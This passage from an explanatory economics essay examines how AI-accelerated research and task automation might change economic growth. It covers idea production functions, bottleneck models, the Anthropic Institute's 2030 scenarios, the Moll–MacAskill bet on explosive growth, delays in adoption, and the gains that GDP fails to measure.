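Growth of 10% a year would be extraordinary, but it would halve within five years. Even so, the 16-fold rise would produce about 44 years of progress at the old pace in the first ten years. Output per person would rise more than technology, because a more productive economy also builds more machines. When capital earns a third of all income, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per person by about 1.5%, so technology 2.4 times as high would mean output per person about 3.7 times as high.

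These results depend heavily on β. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl follow Romer in assuming that β is zero, so in their model AI that doubled scientists' productivity would permanently double the growth rate. They would regard a rise from 2% to 4% as transformational, because so few things have ever raised long-run growth. With β at 2.4, the same improvement in research permanently raises output but raises growth for only a few decades.

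Nobody knows the other exponent, λ, precisely. If it were 0.5, the 16-fold rise in research effort would lift technology growth to 5% at first, and if it were 1, to 20%. But β would have to change with λ to fit the same history of 4% effort growth and 1.25% technology growth, which keeps λ ÷ β fixed. The final level of technology depends only on that ratio, so it is 2.4 times as high in every case.

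### When some fields speed up more than others

Suppose a fifth of all research, in fields such as mathematics and computer science, speeds up 16-fold, and the rest speeds up 3-fold because it needs laboratories. The effect on the economy would depend on how well progress in the faster fields makes up for slower progress in the others.

| How the fields fit together | Speed-up of research as a whole | Growth at first | Technology in the end |
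|---|---|---|---|
| Every field is essential, in fixed proportions | 3 | 2.9% | 1.41 |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.49 |
| Fields are interchangeable | 5.6 | 4.6% | 1.71 |

If fields are interchangeable, the overall speed-up is a weighted average (0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.6). If every field is essential, the slow ones limit overall research speed, and making mathematics infinitely fast would add nothing. Raising the laboratory fields' speed-up from 3-fold to 4-fold would lift initial growth to 3.5%, more than any further progress in mathematics could.

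The true answer probably lies between these cases. Better software cannot cure a disease, but a country that makes fast progress in software and slow progress in medicine still gets richer. Benjamin Jones's elasticity of about 0.5 describes research teams, not whole fields. Researchers can also change fields, and if mathematicians could retrain as biologists once AI had taken over their work, even the essential case would rise from 3-fold to 3.6-fold.

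All these calculations assume that a speed-up is equivalent to extra effort, so that 16 times as much research counts the same as 16 times as many researchers. If AI produced 16 times as many useful results, rather than 16 times as much work, initial growth would be 20% and technology would end up 3.2 times as high. AI might also prove things that no number of human researchers would have managed, as it seems to have done in mathematics. On the other hand, thousands of copies of one model may produce similar ideas and duplicate each other's work more than people do. And if much of the extra output resembles the thin papers that arXiv's moderators complained about, the true rise in effort is smaller than it looks.

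### When growth feeds on itself

So far, research effort has come from outside the formula. Once AI does the research, effort depends on the number of chips and the quality of the software, and better technology improves both. Suppose each 1% rise in technology brings about η% more research effort. The formula becomes:

growth of technology = *a* × *A*^(λη − β)

If λη is larger than β, growth keeps rising as technology improves. With the exponents above, η must exceed 2.4 ÷ 0.75 = 3.2, so each 1% improvement in technology has to raise research effort by more than 3.2%. If a country spends a fixed share of its output on research done by machines, η is only about 1.5 today, because a 1% improvement in technology raises output by about 1.5%. Better technology still increases research effort in that case, but not by enough to keep growth rising on its own.

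The condition is much easier to meet within AI research, where better software directly multiplies the work that the same chips can do, so η is 1. Past progress in AI also implies that λ and β are nearly equal. Their ratio, λ ÷ β, is the *r* of about 1.07 in Tadepalli's calculation. For the whole economy, the ratio is 0.31.

Automation could strengthen the loop in the wider economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a model by Joseph Zeira in which machines take over tasks from people one by one. In that model, output per person grows in the long run at *g* ÷ (1 − α), where *g* is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If technology grows 1.25% a year, output per person grows 1.9% a year when α is a third and 2.5% when α is a half. The η in the formula above is 1 ÷ (1 − α), so it passes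 3.2 when α passes 69%.

In Zeira's model, automation raises both the capital share and the growth rate. Automation has continued for two centuries, yet both stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this with an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967, in which industries that improve quickly shrink as a share of the economy and those that improve slowly grow.

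Suppose half of all workers farm and half care for the sick, and people want food and care in fixed proportions. Farm productivity grows 5% a year and care productivity grows 0.5%. At first the economy grows 2.75% a year. After 50 years, farms are 12 times as productive and need so few people that about 90% of workers are carers. The economy then grows 0.9% a year, although productivity in each sector is still growing as fast as before. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

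Growth need not explode if a few essential research steps still need people. Aghion and colleagues found that growth can stay steady even with nearly complete automation, but can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research. They also describe a case in which AI slows or even ends growth. If AI makes it easy to copy or replace a rival's invention, firms may stop paying for the human research that some steps still require. Bazzichi and colleagues find a milder effect, in which fast replacement leads firms to choose safer projects.

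### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, one of that chapter's three writers, has since tried to quantify the argument with Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford. (He is not Benjamin Jones, whose model of research tasks the Anthropic scenarios apply.) In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), an economy consists of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so tasks cannot easily replace one another. The weak links are the essential tasks that improve slowly.

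A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a worker. The firm saves almost nothing at first, but the savings grow because the machine improves faster than a worker would have. In American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, twenty years after the switch, the task costs about half what it would have cost with people still doing it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

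The estimates rest on what the researchers call a "heroic measurement". They had ChatGPT list tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each period. By this measure, the share of tasks done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. If automation was actually half as fast, the measured gap between machines and people nearly disappears.

The elasticity of 0.3 keeps the gains from even perfect automation small. If a set of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP and machines become infinitely good at them, output rises by a factor of:

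(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of GDP. Infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output if σ were 0.5, and less than 1% at 0.3. Work that a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would add less than a fifth to GDP at 0.3 and half at 0.5, but it would more than triple GDP at 0.75. These are level effects, and they leave out any further discoveries that the AI systems might make.

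Jones and Tonetti add those discoveries in a second step. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set λ to 1 and β to 3 in their idea production function, so ideas get harder to find at about the rate used above. They run the model forward with two settings.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In reality, a shortage of energy or materials would prevent this. This scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read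 as an extreme case than as a forecast.

The outcome depends partly on whether machines take over the last few tasks, such as calming a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten. If they take over everything, growth explodes. If 5% of tasks always need people, machines that are infinitely good at the other 95% raise output about 3.6-fold, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower setting, these futures look almost the same for the next 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth statistics which one they were in.

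In the case between these two, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. What matters then is a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × yearly rate of automation) / 3%

The 0.5% is people's own improvement, the 1.43 comes from the elasticity, and the 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) times the population growth rate. Φ equals 1 when the automation rate is about 1.75% a year, close to the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti measured for American business. Their full calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for business and 2.06 for the computer industry.

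With Φ that close to 1, small errors in its value greatly change the predicted long-run growth rate. If the population grows 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, while a Φ of 0.90 implies 9%. But the economy would take so long to reach either rate that neither matters for anyone alive now, and the prediction of a slow start is more robust than the predicted long-run rate. The figures may also change, according to a warning in the draft.

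Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the great majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. He adds that harm could come sooner, because a criminal who uses AI to disable one essential link, such as the financial system, damages everything that depends on that link.

### Sectors that speed each other up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that a bottleneck slows growth only for as long as it lasts. In their model, innovation in each sector makes research easier in the others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns,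 even if no single loop is.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each doubling of software quality speeds up research enough to produce 0.8 further doublings of software and 0.5 of chips, and each doubling of chips produces 0.5 doublings of software and 0.3 of chips. With software alone, each round of improvement would be smaller than the one before, at 0.8 doublings, then 0.64, then 0.51. With chips included, the rounds of software improvement are 0.8, 0.89, 0.99 and 1.09 doublings, and they keep growing.

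In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity (growth that rises without limit) within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over tasks fast enough.

Davidson and colleagues' result therefore conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's less than the headlines suggest. Growth can explode in both models, and in both the speed of automation determines whether bottlenecks hold it back. They disagree about how fast automation will be. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate on the past, when the human share of tasks fell 1.7% a year in business and about 4% a year in the computer industry. At those rates, the share halves in about 40 and 17 years, respectively. Davidson and colleagues base theirs on recent AI progress, which has been much faster. By Tadepalli's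 estimate, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work in AI research every 131 days.

That pace comes from tasks that AI does at a computer, and applying it to nursing or plumbing would be a large leap. The simulation assumes only 5% automation outside software. Its six-year result does depend on software research becoming completely automatic, with no decisions left to people and no waiting for computing power. Whether AI research can meet that condition is still unsettled, so the six years are not a forecast of when growth will take off.

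### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes one of the boldest arguments about research as a whole. It concludes that advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that this may well be an understatement.

The argument depends on how fast research effort grows, which worldwide is less than 5% a year. By the paper's estimate, the total thinking that AI systems do grows more than 500 times as fast as the total that people do. If human effort grows 4% a year, 500 times that rate is 2,000%, or a 21-fold rise every year. This adds little to the combined effort while AI does only a small share of the thinking, but once AI matches the human total, the combined effort grows rapidly.

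The claim rests on trends in computing power and training methods like those Genewein and colleagues multiplied together, and on improvements made after the main training run, which contribute roughly another factor of three a year.

The idea production function gives a rough estimate of the research effort needed to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. A hundred years of growth at 1.25% makes technology about 3.5 times as high. Reaching that level in ten years would require research effort to jump about 200-fold and then grow at its usual 4% a year. If AI's research effort equalled people's and then grew 21-fold a year, it would supply the 200-fold jump in less than two years. Even if AI's effort grew half as fast, it would still be enough for a century of progress in a decade.

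The premise is that extra thinking counts as extra research. If thinking grew faster than experiments, for example because the number of AI researchers grew but their supply of chips did not, then with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, research effort would at most double. Growth would rise to 2.1%, and the decade would bring about 15 years of progress instead of 100. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* partly allows for this by predicting a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, but its headline figure holds only if experiments do not limit most of the economy's research.

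Experiments could multiply too if machines built the laboratories. The paper predicts that an industrial explosion will follow the one in research, as AI and robots build more factories as well as produce more ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines do all the work of production, including making more machines, so labour no longer limits output. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, a fifth of output goes into new capital and 5% of the capital wears out each year. At those rates, a stock of machines that produces 40% of its own value annually grows 3% a year (0.2 × 40% − 5%). If research doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows 11% a year, and another doubling raises that to 27%. Growth of this kind would need robots that can do the physical work of building, repairing and experimenting, and AI's success with proofs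 does nothing to supply them.

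## Growth forecasts, delays and what GDP leaves out

The formulas that link research to growth treat an idea as useful from the day someone has it. In practice, a company has to turn the idea into a product, someone has to pay for equipment and factories, customers have to change how they work, and governments sometimes have to give permission. These steps take time, and the delays help determine how much a speed-up in research would add to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces, by 2030 or 2040.

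### How long each step has taken

The table gives one well-known example of a long delay at each step.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Lithium-ion batteries, from a key material (1980) to the first sale (1991) | 11 years |
| Investment | Power lines to American farms, from about a tenth of farms (1935) to nine tenths (early 1950s) | Nearly 20 years |
| Adoption | Electricity in American industry, from the first commercial power station (1882) to overtaking steam (1920) | 38 years |
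| Regulation | Golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, from publication (2000) to approval for farming in the Philippines (2021) | 21 years |
| Demand | Video calls, from AT&T's Picturephone (1964) to everyday use (around 2010) | About 45 years |

The dates for electricity come from Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The steps overlap, so adding their times would overstate the total. Many technologies spread faster than these, but the average delay is still long. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

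Electricity was slow to raise productivity partly because owners had built their factories around steam. Many first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order the work was done.

Companies have adopted AI much faster, but mostly in small ways. Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors surveyed 6,000 executives, and according to a Princeton summary (2026), about 70% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week and reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites a survey in which most companies were still experimenting or running pilots, and about a third had begun to use AI at scale.

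Regulation can delay a product indefinitely. A Philippine court revoked the approval of golden rice in 2024, so farmers there were waiting for it again, 24 years after the research was published. For a new drug, trials and review take up most of the roughly 16 years from idea to approval.

Demand could become a bottleneck even in a boom. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, which could leave too few consumers to repay companies for AI innovation. Suppose output doubled while consumers' share of it fell from 70% to 35%. Consumers would buy no more than before, so the boom would not raise what a company could earn by selling them a new product.

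### One formula, two forecasts

Many forecasts count only what firms save when AI does existing work, and leave out new discoveries. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel all used the same formula, which multiplies four numbers to estimate the rise in total factor productivity (TFP). *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu helps to direct, sets out their inputs.

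| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would profit from giving to AI | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The second forecast is ten times the first, although no input differs by more than a factor of three. The gap is so large because the differences in reach, profitability and savings multiply.

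Acemoglu's inputs already look low. They imply that AI will do tasks worth about 4.6% of GDP (20% × 23%) after ten years, but by one cautious estimate it was already doing 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. The next forecast uses that estimate as its starting point. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 30% of GDP after ten years, which would require AI to spread much faster than it has so far. Both forecasts use a formula with no term for research, so neither would change if science sped up.

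### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger model around the same idea and adds a channel for research. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and its lead author, Anton Korinek, works for Anthropic. The second author, Charles Jones, studied weak links with Christopher Tonetti. The paper describes three possible paths for the American economy to the start of 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them.

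The model assumes that AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of American workers, and that robots do not improve. Each scenario specifies how much work AI could do, how much of that work firms give it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
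|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI does | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 0 | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Yearly growth of the stock of ideas | 1.67% | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

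In the substantial scenario, AI could do 30% of the work that people now do and firms use it for 40% of that, so it does 12% of the total. Multiplying that 12% by a cost saving of 0.45 (in logarithms) and labour's 60% share of income gives a TFP rise of about 3%. GDP rises by more because firms install extra machines to do the automated work, and the capital stock is 13.8% larger as a result.

All the scenarios start from the same mid-2026 readings and barely differ before 2027. In *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), Korinek said the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains were rising. The scenarios leave out financial crises, political opposition to data centres and the chance that laid-off workers spend less, leading to further job losses.

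### How much of the 15% comes from research

Almost all the growth in the extreme scenario comes from AI doing ordinary work. Korinek and colleagues use an idea production function like the one economists use for the whole economy, and they assume the country spends a preset share of GDP on research, which was 3.5% in 2024 and rises slowly. In their model, AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy richer. If GDP is 5% higher, the research budget is also 5% higher, and TFP growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%.

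In the extreme scenario, yearly growth in the stock of ideas rises by 0.35 percentage points, while GDP growth rises by 13.4 percentage points. Even if each extra percentage point of growth in ideas added a full point to GDP growth, research would account for less than 3% of the acceleration. The stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. If the larger research budget lasted for decades, the gain would eventually reach about 10%.

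The research effect is small partly because AI is only moderately capable in these scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of cognitive work and makes that work 2.2 times as productive. By the fixed-proportions formula, a research field with no physical tasks would then speed up 1.36-fold, close to the 1.32-fold rise in the model's research budget. Anthropic's study of how scientists use Claude got its 3- to 16-fold figures by assuming that AI did all the non-physical work at a sixteenth of the cost.

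In the Korinek model, tripling research effort would at first raise the growth of ideas to about 5% a year, well below the contribution from ordinary automation. A 16-fold increase would raise it to about 27%, and research would then contribute more than automation. Most of the effect also falls outside the four-year horizon, because better research takes longer than that to accumulate.

Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, because new ideas in their model do not lead to more automation. The model includes better AI only through an assumption about how much AI saves on each task. But research also improves AI, so some of the growth that the model counts as ordinary automation would come from transfer through AI research.

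### The investment the extreme scenario needs

In the extreme scenario, extra capital adds more to GDP than the rise in TFP does. The capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. In the model, the country's capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, and Brown gives 2030 GDP without AI as $33.6 trillion, so the extra capital would be worth about $66 trillion.

*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts spending by the five largest American technology companies at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts that it would roughly double in 2026. If it kept doubling every year, the total for 2026 to 2029 would be about $11 trillion, a sixth of the amount needed for 15% growth by 2030. Other companies would also invest, and each dollar would add more useful capital because chips are becoming cheaper for the work they do, but that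 growth rate still looks very hard to reach.

Korinek and colleagues assumed that investment would respond more strongly than past saving rates would support, reasoning that companies can raise money for chips worldwide and install them within a year or two. If investment responds much more weakly, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage falls 9% below its path without AI.

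### Moll and Imas: five assumptions and a bet

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* appeared in the same month as a sceptical essay by two economists who expect AI to go on improving very fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that growth theory allows an explosion. They argue that it would take five things, all of which must hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
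2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, not on things that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively.

They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. Even that would be a large change, since an economy grows by 35% over 15 years at 2% a year but doubles at 4.7%. At 16.6%, it is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Growth would also take time to rise. If it rose steadily from 2%, it would have to pass 7% by the fifteenth year for the economy to double in that time.

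Of these assumptions, faster science bears on the fifth, and the evidence from the laboratory sciences supports Moll and Imas's doubts about it. Research as a whole cannot explode if cell cultures and clinical trials still take as long as they do now. But in the Korinek model, one year of 15% growth does not need an explosion in research, because automating ordinary work can produce it if firms adopt AI and invest fast enough. Moll and Imas also show that a standard textbook model can produce a short-term growth explosion simply by replacing labour with capital. Automated research matters more for whether such growth could last.

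Moll has bet on this view, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak from a year or more earlier. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. In the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win around 2030.

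At four to one, the bet makes sense for Moll if he thinks the chance of such growth is below 20%, and for MacAskill if he thinks it is higher. Their estimates could be close to 20% or far from it. Money would be worth less to most people in a world that had just become much richer, so the fast-growth side is less attractive than the odds alone would make it. Moll would win even if growth reached 12%, although the essay calls growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

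### Would the gains come from research or from ordinary work?

In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs, not from scientific discovery, which executives at AI companies often present as its main benefit. They thought that research and development accounts for only a modest part of past productivity growth, and that an AI system able to do all of a researcher's job would also be able to do most other jobs.

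The relative size of cognitive work and research suggests that automating ordinary cognitive work would raise GDP more in the short run. Cognitive work earns about 37% of American income, according to the figures in the Korinek model, while research takes about 3.5% of GDP. If AI did all existing research for free, the direct saving would be at most 3.5% of GDP. Any larger gain has to come from new ideas, which still have to go through development, investment and adoption, whereas a firm that automates its invoices only has to adopt the software.

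Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a simulation in which growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of all useful tasks. The extreme Anthropic scenario has the same share of tasks automated, but growth of 15.4%. Stronger bottlenecks between tasks would lower growth. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production alone could speed up growth dramatically, while automating research alone had more ambiguous effects.

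Over several decades, research could matter more than automating remote work. Automating all remote work would give GDP a one-time increase of perhaps half. Permanently tripling research effort would eventually raise output per person by about two thirds, and a 16-fold increase would nearly quadruple it. Most of the gain from research would arrive after 2030, so forecasts to 2030 and to 2060 can reasonably differ on which source is larger.

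Progress in mathematics counts against part of Erdil and Barnett's argument. While most firms still saw little effect from AI on ordinary work, AI systems proved theorems that experts had failed to prove, so at least one kind of research did not have to wait for broad automation. Their argument fits laboratory science better, because that work, like many ordinary jobs, requires manual skill, judgement and coordination.

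A commenter in the forum discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* suggests that growth depends more on research, design and coordination than on how much machines can physically produce. If so, faster research would remove one of the main limits on automation, and there would be less reason to treat the two as competing. The comment offers no measurements. A good test would be whether firms with idle machines and money to spend are held back mostly by a lack of new designs.

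### What people expect

Most people surveyed expect much slower growth than the heads of AI companies do. In a survey published in March 2026, the median respondent in each group (academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the public) expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and GDP to grow about 2.5% a year. The Princeton summary gives Dario Amodei's forecast as 10% to 20%, far above that of the median AI company employee.

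EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar finding in October, with roughly four in five people in every group thinking the world would have changed little by the end of 2030. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by then under singularity-like conditions, the level in the extreme scenario.

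Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August about when AI would manage various tasks, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They put each person's answers into their model, and the median result was growth of 5.3% a year by 2030. That is about twice the rate the public gave in a separate survey that asked about growth directly. The two surveys had different samples, but the gap suggests that people either do not work out what their views of AI imply for the economy or expect delays that the model leaves out.

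The adults disagreed most about discovery. About 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks that suited it. Executives in Bloom's survey were more optimistic. They expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three years, although they had seen little effect in the last three.

Even well-informed forecasts can be wrong. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that an economist in the late 1960s had good reasons to predict faster growth. The world's population was growing at close to its fastest rate, more people were going to university, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. Instead, American growth slumped after 1970.

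### What productivity statistics show

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6% a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. In *Will AI-Powered Scientific Discovery Catalyze Economic Growth?* (2025), Google's chief economist, Curto Millet, cites an official estimate that the slowdown after 2005 cost the United States more than $10 trillion, and argues that AI could reverse the slowdown by helping scientists search through huge numbers of possible molecules and designs.

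There are signs of faster growth, but it is unclear how much AI has contributed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson thinks companies are starting to see returns on years of AI investment, though he said several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

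The formula for cost savings suggests that AI's direct contribution was small. With the Korinek model's starting values, AI had raised TFP by a total of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 alone is 1.3 points above the average. Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as ordinary year-to-year swings, or from effects of AI that the formula misses.

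Tania Babina and her coauthors found that companies which increased their investment in AI had about one percentage point more productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024, according to Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*. Well-run companies may be both more productive and more likely to invest in AI, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to AI. Most of that period also came before the current generation of models.

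Official statistics both overstate and understate AI's economic contribution. According to a 2026 opinion article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, GDP immediately counts the enormous spending on data centres as output, which makes AI's early contribution look too large. But companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment, so statisticians miss part of what they have created. GDP also misses productivity gains that spread to other firms. The same problems hid the early benefits of computers.

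### Free knowledge and longer lives

GDP adds up what people pay for goods and services, so free knowledge enters it only when someone uses the knowledge to make a product better or cheaper. GDP includes the electricity and chips used to produce OpenAI's October proofs, but not the theorems, which are free to read.

Cheaper research can lower measured output. Statisticians value most university research at what it costs, because it isn't sold. Suppose a university spends $10 million a year on mathematics and AI then produces the same theorems for $1 million. GDP would include $9 million less mathematics, and the productivity statistics would show no improvement. If the university spent the savings on something else, GDP would stay the same, even though the country would have the same theorems plus whatever the savings paid for.

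GDP also misses help that people get from AI at home. Someone who asks an AI system a legal question instead of paying a lawyer $300 is $300 better off, but GDP falls by $300 unless they spend the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues leave home use of AI out of their model for this reason. Moll and Imas also accept that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI, so a forecast of 4% growth does not imply that the benefits will be small.

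The largest omission is probably health. If a pill that costs $100 a year gives each of a million people one extra year of healthy life, it adds $100 million to GDP. Health economists often value a healthy year at about $100,000, so the benefit is worth $100 billion, a thousand times as much. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that Americans' longer lives after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or half of GDP at the time, and almost none of that appears in GDP.

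Longer lives can also lower GDP per person, because many of the people a new treatment saves have already retired. A million extra retired people would add 0.3% to the American population but very little to output, so GDP per person would fall by up to about $270. In the bet between Moll and MacAskill, a cure for a common cancer could therefore count slightly against the side that expected AI to transform the economy.
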